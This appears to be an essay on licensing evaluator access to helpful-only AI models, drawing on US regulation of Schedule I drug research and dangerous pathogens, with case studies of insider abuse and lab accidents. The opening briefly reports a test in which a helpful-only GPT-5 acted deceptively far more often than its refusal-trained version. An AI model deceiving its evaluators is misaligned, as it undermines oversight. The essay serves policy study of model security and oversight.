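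Nobody has published the same experiment with a helpful-only version. The nearest comparison is Apollo Research's test of GPT-5, in which the helpful-only version acted deceptively far more often than the refusal-trained one. Because the difference was so large, evaluators running a helpful-only agent should design the sandbox as if the agent had no restraint.

Many uses of a helpful-only model don't require it to act as an agent. An expert asking it about pathogens needs only its answers, and so does a red teamer who wants it to write attack prompts. Without tools or a network connection, the model can't break into another company's systems, however it was trained. The developer would still have to worry about who could log in and what they might do with the answers.

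## How research with banned drugs is licensed, audited and abused

The United States has licensed scientists to work with banned drugs for more than fifty years, so there is a long record of how such a system works. These drugs are in Schedule I, the most restricted of the five classes in US law. Schedule I includes heroin, LSD and psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024), a report by the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, lists the legal criteria for the class: a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. Doctors can't prescribe these drugs, but scientists can study them if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug law.

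### From application to approval

A pharmacologist in New York who wants to test psilocybin on rats needs approval from her university and her state before she applies to DEA. Columbia University's *Controlled Substances Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells researchers there to get the state licence first. Schedule I drugs need a different class of licence from less restricted ones. DEA's *Researchers Manual* (2022) has a checklist for the federal application.

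The application includes a research protocol. The federal rule, eCFR's *Research protocols*, requires the researcher to supply a CV and a list of her publications. She also has to state the purpose of the study, the amount of psilocybin she needs, the number and species of animals, the dose, and how and for how long she will give it. Approval therefore covers a particular project as well as a person. To go beyond the approved protocol later, she has to submit a supplement, which DEA processes in the same way as the original.

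DEA checks that the application is complete and sends it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's Controlled Substance Staff then advises DEA on the "qualifications and competency of the applicant" and the merits of the protocol. Meanwhile, DEA's local field office inspects the laboratory's security and checks the background of everyone who will handle the drug. If the pharmacologist wanted to give psilocybin to people, she would first have to submit a separate clinical trial application to the FDA. That application generally takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

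DEA makes the final decision on an application. The health department, which includes the FDA, can find that an applicant is unqualified or that a protocol lacks merit, but it has to give DEA its reasons in writing. If DEA then intends to refuse the application, it has 10 days to issue a formal order asking the applicant to show why it shouldn't be refused. The applicant can demand a hearing, and the health department has to supply testimony and documents supporting its finding, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule.

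The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances* sets short deadlines for these steps. DEA has 7 days to forward the application, the health department has 21 days to assess it, and DEA has another 10 days to issue the registration. That adds up to 38 days for the rat study, or 47 for a clinical trial, for which the health department gets 30 days instead of 21. If the agencies miss these deadlines, the rule requires only that they tell the applicant in writing.

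DEA can later suspend or revoke the registration if, for example, the researcher falsified an application, committed a drug felony or lost her state licence. It can also do so if her conduct makes her registration "inconsistent with the public interest", which gives DEA a good deal of discretion.

### Storage, stock records and inspections

Once registered, the pharmacologist orders psilocybin on an official form and keeps it in what the federal security rules call a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet". Universities often add their own requirements. The University of Arizona's handbook (2024), for instance, covers everything from ordering drugs to destroying them, and includes some of the chemicals used to make them.

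DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) restates that every registrant must count its stock when it starts work and again every two years. Researchers must also record what they receive and use, renew their registration every year and let DEA inspect their premises. After a theft or significant loss, they have one business day to notify DEA in writing. DEA has separate forms for reporting thefts and losses and for recording drugs a registrant destroys.

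The records should balance:

opening stock + deliveries − recorded use − recorded destruction = closing stock.

Suppose the pharmacologist starts with none of the drug, receives 10 grams and records that she used 6. If an inspector finds 3 grams in the cabinet, 1 gram is missing. But if she gave the rats only 5 grams, took 1 gram home and wrote down 6, the inspector will find the expected 4 grams.

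Stock records are therefore better at revealing a burglar or a careless colleague than theft by the person who keeps them. To catch her, somebody would have to compare the recorded doses with the number of rats, or notice something odd in the laboratory. The approved protocol does limit how much she can order, and so how much she can take. DEA also sets annual national production quotas for the Schedule I drugs that manufacturers make for approved research (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

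### What the rules cost science

The British scientists David Nutt and Leslie King and the American pharmacologist David Nichols made the best-known case against these controls in their 2013 paper, *Effects of Schedule I Drug Laws on Neuroscience Research and Treatment Innovation*. They argued that the rules on cannabis, MDMA and psychedelics make it difficult and often almost impossible to study how the drugs work and whether they could treat conditions such as depression. They also criticized international treaties and other countries' laws, so the DEA is responsible for only part of the problem they described.

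The American criteria are also partly circular. A drug is in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use. Researchers can change that only by showing that the drug works as a treatment, but Schedule I status makes the necessary studies harder.

Researchers can wait much longer than the 38 days in the rule. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in January 2020 that some researchers had reported to her institute that they waited more than a year for a new Schedule I registration. These reports don't establish an average wait, but they suggest that the official time limits had little force.

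GAO's count of new research registrations gives some idea of how much work went ahead anyway. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Fiscal year | All Schedule I drugs | Psilocybin | All other Schedule I drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 153 | 4 | 149 |
| 2019 | 189 | 11 | 178 |
| 2020 | 113 | 16 | 97 |
| 2021 | 120 | 26 | 94 |
| 2022 | 134 | 39 | 95 |

Psilocybin registrations rose almost tenfold under essentially the same rules, and GAO reviewed 139 psilocybin trials listed in a federal database in September 2023. So "almost impossible" overstates the difficulty of studying a drug that attracts enough money and interest. But registrations for all other Schedule I drugs fell by 36% between 2018 and 2022. The pandemic may explain the drop in 2020, but it less convincingly explains why the numbers were no higher in 2022.

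These figures count only approvals, so they can't show how many studies the rules prevented. They leave out anyone who gave up halfway or chose an easier drug to study, as well as new projects by researchers who were already registered.

Faster approval would remove only some of the obstacles. Researchers also struggle to find drugs pure enough for clinical use and suitable places to test and store them, according to a GAO passage quoted by Marijuana Moment, a drug policy news site.

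### The HALT Fentanyl Act

The government has recognised some of these problems. GAO reported in 2021 that a working group including DEA had recommended reviewing the registration process for redundant or inefficient steps. Congress went further in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The Act mainly bans chemical relatives of fentanyl, making permanent a temporary ban that Congress had extended several times, as Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* explains. But its research provisions apply to every Schedule I drug, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) points out.

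The main change is a faster route for research that the health, defence or veterans' department runs or funds, or that uses a drug the FDA has allowed someone to test in people. A scientist who already has a research registration for any Schedule I or II drug can start 30 days after sending the Attorney General a notice. The notice must name the drug and the quantity, and show that the project qualifies and that state law allows it. A scientist without a registration sends the same notice, and the Attorney General then has 45 days to register the applicant or begin a formal refusal.

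The notice doesn't have to include a protocol or a CV. In effect, the Act relies on the FDA or the department funding the work to have already judged its merits. This avoids a second scientific review, but it may exclude a laboratory study with only private funding if no one has permission to test the drug in people.

The 45-day limit is a week longer than the 38 days the old rule allowed for laboratory studies. For researchers already registered, the more important change is that permission takes effect after 30 days without DEA having to approve it.

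The Act also removes several smaller obstacles:

- Colleagues can work under one scientist's registration if that scientist accepts responsibility for what they do with the drugs. The Attorney General has 30 days to object to a particular person.
- One registration can cover several sites if they are in the same city or county and belong to the same institution.
- A researcher who adds another drug from the same schedule, or a less restricted one, doesn't need a new inspection, though DEA can still carry one out.
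- Researchers can make small amounts of a drug for their own studies without registering as manufacturers, but they can't grow cannabis.
- If a drug enters Schedule I while someone is studying it, the work can continue, provided that the researcher already has a Schedule I registration and applies for the new drug within 90 days.

As of July 2025, only 38 researchers were registered with DEA to study the newly banned fentanyl relatives. In *HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact Research*, UCLA told its scientists to apply if they wanted to continue and otherwise to dispose of the substances as soon as possible.

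The research reforms have been slow to take effect. Congress gave the Attorney General six months to issue rules explaining how they would work, and let those rules take effect before public comment to speed up the process. The deadline passed on January 16, 2026. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reports that there were still no rules on July 16. No title in DEA (2026)'s list of rules and notices from June to December 2 refers to them.

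One scientist with a Schedule II registration sent a notice under the new route anyway, and also filed an ordinary application. Nobody answered the notice, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the Act, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026). The group campaigned for the research provisions and opposed the ban, and it draws its evidence about researchers' experiences mostly from its own members. But its account of the missed deadline is consistent with DEA's list.

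A researcher could read the Act as permission to begin after 30 days without a reply, but unauthorised work with a Schedule I drug is a federal crime. The researcher would also need to find a willing supplier. Under the Act, a copy of the researcher's application is enough proof for a supplier if the drug has just entered Schedule I. The Act has no matching provision for the 30-day notice, so a cautious company may insist on seeing a registration that the researcher doesn't have.

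### When one university grew all the research cannabis

Permission to study a drug isn't much use without a suitable supply. From 1968, the University of Mississippi grew cannabis for research under a federal contract, and for about half a century it was the only licensed source in the country.

The government defended this arrangement partly by citing the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty. The treaty requires a government agency to buy all legally grown cannabis and control the wholesale trade, with an exception for medicinal cannabis, but it doesn't require that there be only one grower. Under the current rules for research cannabis, the DEA buys crops from several registered growers and resells them.

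Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, challenged the monopoly long before it ended. In 2001 he applied to grow research cannabis, which would have made him the second supplier. An administrative law judge at the DEA recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

Researchers who were unhappy with the cannabis Mississippi sent them had little recourse. In Arizona, the physician Sue Sisley was running a trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. PBS NewsHour reported in 2017 that some of the cannabis her team received contained mould, and that one batch described as 13% THC, the main intoxicating compound, tested at about 8%. In the trial's results, published in 2021, none of the active preparations did significantly better than the placebo. Cannabis may not have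 helped, but the supply problems made that harder to judge.

In *Compromised External Validity* (2017), Daniela Vergara and colleagues found that government cannabis was also much less potent and less varied than cannabis on sale in several American cities. Researchers could therefore learn little about the products in shops, even from a well-run trial. The problem was difficult to fix because Mississippi had a monopoly, and researchers couldn't legally order a stronger or more varied supply from anyone else in the country.

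DEA announced in an August 2016 policy statement that it would accept more growers. Companies applied, but DEA went years without making a decision. Sisley's Scottsdale Research Institute sued in 2019 to force one. DEA published new rules in December 2020 and began to approve other growers in 2021. The list of notices from 2026 includes the Scottsdale institute, Groff NA Hemplex and Biopharmaceutical Research Company alongside the University of Mississippi. In February, DEA (2026) published an Arizona company's application to produce cannabis, extracts and THC for clinical trials.

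Becoming a grower still isn't easy. DEA refused one applicant in November 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *DEA Issues Order Against Mystery LLC*, applicants need a site that DEA can inspect and a genuine agreement to supply a registered customer. This prevents people from growing cannabis without a research buyer, but it also means a new grower has to find a customer before it has anything to sell.

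Researchers gained a much wider choice of cannabis in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III. Until then, they could obtain cannabis only from bulk manufacturers registered with the DEA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes for FDA Approved Marijuana*. Registered researchers can now also use products from state-licensed medical businesses that have a federal registration, so they can study the same products that patients buy. Other cannabis stayed in Schedule I. Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, reports that a proposal to move it was still awaiting a judge's decision as of November 6.

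### Scientists who broke the rules

The chemist Alexander Shulgin had a DEA registration that allowed him to possess and analyse Schedule I drugs at his home laboratory in California. In 1991, he and his wife, Ann, published *PiHKAL*, which included instructions for making scores of psychedelic compounds. DEA agents raided the laboratory in 1994 and found drug samples that strangers had sent him for testing, which his registration didn't allow him to accept. He paid a $25,000 fine and gave up the registration. Earlier DEA inspections, scheduled in advance, had reportedly found nothing wrong.

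Nobody showed that Shulgin had sold drugs from the laboratory. The DEA's renewed interest seems to have come from the book, which its officials regarded as a manual for illegal chemists. The samples were a violation, but a quieter researcher with the same samples might have kept the registration for years.

Sonja Farak's case is a clearer example of theft, though she tested drugs for the police rather than doing research. She worked at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Amherst, where chemists compared seized drugs with reference samples of known purity. According to the state's highest court in *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* (2018), Farak first took the laboratory's own reference samples, including methamphetamine, and later stole from police evidence. She used drugs at work for about eight years. A colleague noticed in January 2013 that some evidence was missing,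 and Farak later pleaded guilty. Courts dismissed thousands of convictions because of her misconduct.

Like the pharmacologist with her psilocybin, Farak had legitimate reasons to open the containers and use up small amounts of their contents. Her thefts became easy to notice only when she took evidence that a colleague would look for.

While chair of anthropology at New York University, John Buettner-Janusch made LSD and the sedative methaqualone in his university laboratory. A fellow professor and a laboratory assistant grew suspicious and let federal agents search the lab. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Buettner-Janusch* (1981). An audit of drug stocks wouldn't have helped, because drugs he made himself would never have appeared in the records.

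In both criminal cases, people who worked nearby noticed the problem, and in Shulgin's case a published book drew attention to him. None of the three was caught by a routine stock count. But these cases are well known partly because they were unusual. When an inspector finds a discrepancy early, the researcher may just get a warning or give up the registration, and few people outside the laboratory hear about it.

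Three cases over several decades can't show how common such abuse is. GAO counted 13,889 criminal investigations involving Schedule I drugs that DEA closed between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, but that total doesn't separate registered researchers from drug traffickers. A better estimate would divide the thefts and losses that researchers report by the number of registered researchers, though it would still miss a scientist who steals a gram and records it as a dose given.

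## How research with dangerous pathogens is licensed, audited and abused

The United States also licenses work with the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous, through the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program together. It requires an FBI check on everyone with access to these materials, so its record is better evidence than drug registration about whether vetting people prevents misuse.

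GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) traces the programme to a case in which someone illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous agents, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to register. Congress extended the controls to possession and use in 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people.

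### What is on the list

The main list for human health, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, includes Ebola, smallpox, the plague bacterium, and poisons such as ricin. A second list covers agents that threaten both people and animals, including anthrax. The Department of Agriculture has further lists for livestock and crops.

The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises this coverage for including only whole genomes and leaving out shorter sequences that could be dangerous.

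Scientists can keep small amounts of toxin without registering, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin. Anyone who supplies these amounts must still record who the recipient is and why they need the toxin. Dead pathogens are also exempt, so a laboratory can send killed anthrax to a colleague without the approval that live anthrax requires.

Since 2012, the most dangerous agents have formed a separate class called Tier 1. The health department (HHS) rule that created the class, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), reserves it for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. Anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox are in Tier 1.

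The select agent list last changed in January 2025. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the government removed five agents and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. It had also proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but kept them there after public comment. APHIS says the reviewers considered, among other things, whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on the disease it causes.

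Three of the five removed agents were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. They had been among the agents laboratories most often registered with CDC, so the change may noticeably reduce the programme's workload.

### Registering a laboratory and checking its staff

A university that wants to develop a plague vaccine applies to CDC for a certificate, which lasts up to three years and covers particular agents and activities at one location. The university must write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and appoint a responsible official who works on site and makes sure the laboratory follows the rules. Inspectors visit before the programme issues the certificate.

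If the university later wants to add another agent or change its experiments, it needs approval first. Laboratories told GAO that simple amendments took weeks or months and that major changes to buildings could take a year or more. One laboratory lost a grant while it waited.

Some experiments need separate permission even in a registered laboratory. For example, a researcher needs approval to deliberately make a listed pathogen resistant to a drug if the resistance could make the disease harder to control and the pathogen isn't known to acquire it naturally.

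Everyone with access must pass a security risk assessment by the FBI. Access includes being able to gain possession of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. The FBI checks for anything that bars a person under federal law, including a conviction or pending indictment for a serious crime, unlawful drug use, and a past commitment to a mental institution. The government can also refuse someone an intelligence or law enforcement agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, and anyone refused can appeal.

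The FBI couldn't finish all these checks in time when the system began. The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs* reports that researchers who had submitted their paperwork by a November deadline could get provisional approval if their background checks were incomplete. Without provisional approval, the delays could have stopped legitimate work, but it let some people use dangerous agents before their vetting was complete.

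### Extra checks for Tier 1

In its assessment, the FBI mainly looks for disqualifying facts. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable, before giving them access and for as long as they have it. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect safety or security, and receive annual briefings on recognising insider threats.

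The rules require a laboratory to have procedures for judging a scientist's suitability but let it decide most of what those procedures involve. One university might interview the scientist's former supervisors, while another relies on a questionnaire. An employer may also be reluctant to exclude a scientist who brings in grants.

Physical security is also stricter. A Tier 1 laboratory needs at least three barriers between the outside and the agents. It also needs alarms, and guards or police who can respond within 15 minutes. If they can't, the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. Smallpox requires four barriers, and anyone who works with it unescorted needs a Top Secret clearance.

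### Shipments, records and inspections

A laboratory must get approval for each shipment of a live select agent. The sender and recipient must normally both be registered for the agent, and the approval expires after 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert the programme immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late.

Laboratories keep an inventory of their long-term stocks and a log of everyone who enters the areas where they store or use select agents. They must report a theft or loss immediately, even if they have already recovered the material. They must also immediately report a release, which can be as small as one worker's exposure in a spill. In each case, they follow up with a written report within seven days.

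The programme inspects laboratories for registration and renewal, and its policy is to inspect them at least once in between. In 2017 it decided to make all of these interim inspections unannounced. Inspectors read records, interview staff and look over the laboratory. This can take one day at a simple site or a couple of weeks at a large one.

The latest annual report, which came out in September 2025 and covers 2024, contains these figures from the Federal Select Agent Program:

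| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Share registered for Tier 1 agents | 52% |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with active FBI assessments | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The laboratory later recovered the material in one of the nine losses, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. None of the releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. These figures are reassuring, but they depend heavily on what laboratories notice and choose to report.

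The programme's officials know that their records of who holds select agents are incomplete. Since 2003, laboratories without the right registration have found that they held select agents at least 100 times, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting for Discovered Select* (2026). Sometimes a scientist had left without handing over samples, or an old label used an obsolete name. In the best-known case, staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in 2014.

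In September 2026, CDC proposed a rule that would explicitly require anyone who finds such material to report it immediately on a new form. The public comment period closed on November 9. The government had said in December 2024 that it was still working on wider changes to the biosafety and security rules.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacteria. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

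Part of the case was genetic. Scientists working with the FBI identified four unusual variants in the letters' spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories' anthrax stocks. Eight samples had all four variants, and the FBI traced those samples to a flask in Ivins's care.

A National Academies committee reviewed this work in 2011 and found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the collection of samples was not a complete record of every stock. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the FBI's other evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

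Even a perfect match to the flask would not have identified the sender, because other people had access to its contents. The FBI also relied on records showing that Ivins had spent an unusual amount of time in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. Entry logs can help investigators after an attack, but a guard has no obvious reason to stop a scientist who is working late with permission.

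If the FBI was right about Ivins, its own risk assessment would probably not have stopped him. The assessment did not exist in 2001, but he kept working with anthrax for several years after it began in 2003. A panel of behavioural experts later studied his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from his security clearance. The panel knew the FBI's conclusion, so the warning signs may have looked clearer to them than they did at the time. Still, the Tier 1 suitability rules are meant to find this kind of information, which a search for convictions would miss.

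### The infection that Texas A&M didn't report

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella* after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. The university should have told the CDC immediately but did not until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, had requested its records. It had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

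CDC first stopped the university's *Brucella* research and then, at the end of June 2007, all its work with select agents. CDC inspectors found further violations, including missing samples and access by people without approval. In 2008, the university agreed to pay $1 million.

The penalties were serious, but routine inspections had not uncovered the infection. An inspector can compare an accident log with the official reports, but an accident missing from both is much harder to find. The system failed mainly because the people at the university who knew about the worker's illness did not tell the regulator.

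### Live anthrax shipped as dead

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for research on a faster way to identify bacteria. Staff treated the samples with a chemical to kill the bacteria, saw no growth on test plates after 24 hours, and sent the samples to other CDC laboratories with less protective equipment. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none became ill.

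CDC investigators found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had used a method unsuitable for anthrax spores. They also concluded that a harmless strain would have served the purpose and removed most of the danger even if the treatment had failed. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that CDC temporarily halted shipments from its high-security laboratories.

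In May 2015, a private laboratory exposed a larger failure when it found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Dugway had used radiation to kill the spores and then checked part of each batch for survivors. GAO reports that Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world over 12 years. Agency documents record no resulting infections.

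A simple calculation shows how such a check can fail. Suppose k live spores remain in a batch, a tester checks a random fraction f of it, and every live spore in that fraction would grow. The chance that the test finds none is

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If the tester checks 5% of a batch with ten survivors, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 survivors, it is about 8%. These numbers are invented, and a real check could be less reliable because spores damaged by radiation may grow too slowly for a short test to detect.

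Because of the mistake, the shipments also bypassed the transfer controls. Dugway believed the anthrax was dead, so the shipments fell under the exemption and recipients didn't need to be registered. Even if every scientist involved had passed an FBI check, the samples would have been no safer.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to kill pathogens completely between 2003 and 2015. Rules introduced in 2017 require laboratories to validate their methods, test for surviving pathogens and sign a certificate that accompanies the treated material.

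### What GAO found about the inspectors

GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent. CDC and APHIS both operate laboratories that the programme regulates, so each agency was partly responsible for overseeing itself. To avoid this, they had agreed to swap some inspections. APHIS would lead those at CDC's laboratories, and from March 2015 CDC would lead those at the Department of Agriculture's laboratories. But APHIS led at least three of the inspections assigned to CDC that year, and its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

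Among other advantages, the arrangement let inspectors ask CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar equipment and respond quickly to an emergency. In Great Britain, by contrast, a separate health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens.

GAO also heard complaints that inspectors spent their time on the wrong things, such as counting vials and checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Some experts thought the programme should have paid more attention to whether laboratories' procedures worked, and that this neglect might have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. Programme officials replied that laboratories were responsible for validating their own procedures, and that it was much easier to check for a lock on a door than to measure whether people worked safely.

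The programme had too few inspectors, and they often spent 30% to 50% of their time travelling. In 2016, about 27% of CDC's inspection reports missed the 30-business-day target. The slowest took 224 business days, so a laboratory could wait most of a year for written findings about a safety problem.

By September 2020, the Federal Select Agent Program had acted on all 11 of GAO's recommendations. GAO says the programme had enforced the inspection swap, commissioned an outside review of its independence, and begun to schedule inspections partly by risk. Inspection reports now arrive faster too. The programme issued 164 in 2025, after an average of 19 business days, and 88% were on time. But CDC and APHIS still run both the programme and some of the laboratories it regulates, so a smaller conflict of interest remains.

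A federal licence did not guarantee good security. An earlier GAO review, in 2008, found that CDC had approved two laboratories of the highest biosafety level despite weak perimeter security. Three others had nearly all the protections GAO looked for because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed stricter rules of their own. The Tier 1 requirements for barriers and alarms came four years later.

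### What vetting can and can't catch

Vetting works best against people whose known history makes them a risk. It can keep out someone with a serious criminal conviction, and suitability checks may catch a colleague's worrying behaviour. In 2024, the programme denied access to 18 people, but nobody can tell how many of them would have done harm. The checks may also discourage some dangerous people from applying.

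It is much harder to pick out a rare future attacker among people with clean records. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with active assessments would someday misuse a pathogen, and that a psychological test could identify such a person 90% of the time while wrongly flagging only 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 178 harmless people. The chance that any flagged person was the attacker would be

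0.9 / (0.9 + 178) ≈ 0.5%.

Excluding everyone the test flagged would force about 178 innocent people out of their work in order to stop one attacker, and the test would still miss that attacker one time in ten. Real tests are probably less accurate. So a laboratory can use warning signs as a reason to look more closely at someone, but would often be wrong to treat them as proof.

Inventory records are worse at revealing thefts of pathogens than thefts of drugs. If a researcher takes a gram of psilocybin, the stock is a gram short. But experts told GAO that someone could secretly take a little material from a vial and grow more, and inventory checks would not show it. At the time of GAO's review, programme officials said laboratories had reported no thefts since at least 2003, and the figures for 2024 also show none. Thefts may be very rare, but a vial count would miss the kind a trained microbiologist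 is most likely to attempt.

Entry logs and transfer records are more useful, though they may not prevent the first harm. They can narrow down who had the chance to take a sample, and they help officials warn every recipient when a shipment turns out to be dangerous.

Accidents need different safeguards. The staff at CDC and Dugway meant to send out harmless samples, so vetting them more closely would not have helped. More reliable methods of killing the pathogen, and better tests to confirm it was dead, could have prevented those shipments. Using a harmless strain would have protected CDC's staff even if every other precaution had failed. Good containment protects people from honest mistakes, but it does much less to stop an approved scientist from deliberately taking a sample out of the lab.

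An inspector could catch a dangerous procedure before an accident by asking for evidence that a laboratory's method of killing a pathogen works, but not by counting vials. At Texas A&M, staff and administrators had the information that mattered. The rules now require laboratories to give staff contact details for government hotlines that take anonymous reports of concerns, which may help when an employer wants to keep an accident quiet.

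### How many papers a million dollars bought

Scientists worried from the start that these controls would slow research on vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* describes Arturo Casadevall and David Relman's argument that the rules could hinder this work and so leave society more vulnerable to disease.

In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They estimated that the cost of research, measured by papers per million dollars of funding, had risen roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. They also studied a pathogen that the programme didn't regulate. The last column is the earlier figure divided by the later one.

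| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Unregulated comparison | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated pathogen also became more expensive, so the new rules can't account for the whole increase. If the same general trend affected all three pathogens, dividing it out leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

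Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of regulation. The government greatly increased biodefence spending after the anthrax letters, and some of that money went into laboratories and products rather than papers. If funding for a field rose tenfold and the number of papers only doubled, each paper would appear to cost five times as much, even if the rules had slowed no experiments. Money may also have gone to weaker projects once the best ones had funding.

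More encouragingly, the same study found that after 2002 more researchers published on these pathogens, new authors entered the field, and more organisations worked together. The rules evidently didn't stop research, but the study doesn't show how much more scientists could have done with the same money under lighter controls.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told his university in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents investigated. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said investigators had misled him into signing. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

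Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of illegally bringing plague into the country, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a mislabelled and unlicensed shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania. Most of the others concerned drug-company payments that the university said he had diverted from it. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

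Many scientists thought the government had made an example of Butler. Before the trial, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general that the case could discourage researchers from studying dangerous pathogens. Prosecutors could reply that the shipping rules protected the public and that the financial charges were unrelated to his report of the missing vials. But colleagues would have known that this report had brought the FBI to his laboratory, and one who later found a gap in an inventory might have hesitated to report it.

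There is no good measure of how many did. Laboratories still reported nine apparent losses in 2024, so fear of prosecution hasn't ended reporting, though a researcher may find it much easier to admit a clerical error than a missing vial of plague. Dias and colleagues found that the number of authors grew, which makes a mass departure from the field unlikely. Some experienced researchers may still have left, because new funding was attracting other people who could have replaced them in the count.

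## What a licence for evaluators could copy, and what it could not

Nobody appears to issue a licence for helpful-only models yet. The closest thing to a draft is the RUSI framework that Hurel and colleagues wrote with support from Google, which develops frontier models and so has an interest in its recommendations for developers. Hurel and colleagues name seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. They rate how much each type of access adds to each risk, then recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls.

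Of the 21 groups of controls, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for 8 and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the other 13. They give no outside authority a role, so the result is closer to a contract than a licence. A licence needs a third party to grant it, check that the holder complies, and revoke it if necessary. The drug and pathogen systems have worked this way for decades, but some of their methods work only for physical things.

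### How a model differs from a vial

A scientist keeps psilocybin or plague bacteria in her own laboratory, so the regulator depends heavily on her records. An evaluator who uses a hosted model never possesses it. The developer's server can record every question and answer, whatever records the evaluator keeps, and the developer can cut off access at once, which an inspector cannot do with material in a scientist's freezer.

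The model's answers are much harder to control. An evaluator can photograph the screen or memorise a protocol, and nothing will be missing from the server. A microbiologist can also take a trace of a culture unnoticed, but needs skill and equipment to grow more, whereas anyone can copy text.

Stolen weights are worse, because nobody can recall them and the copies don't decay. A thief would need powerful computers to run a frontier model, but could still sell or publish the weights. Evaluators can use a helpful-only model as an attacker or a target without holding its weights, so a licence shouldn't include the weights.

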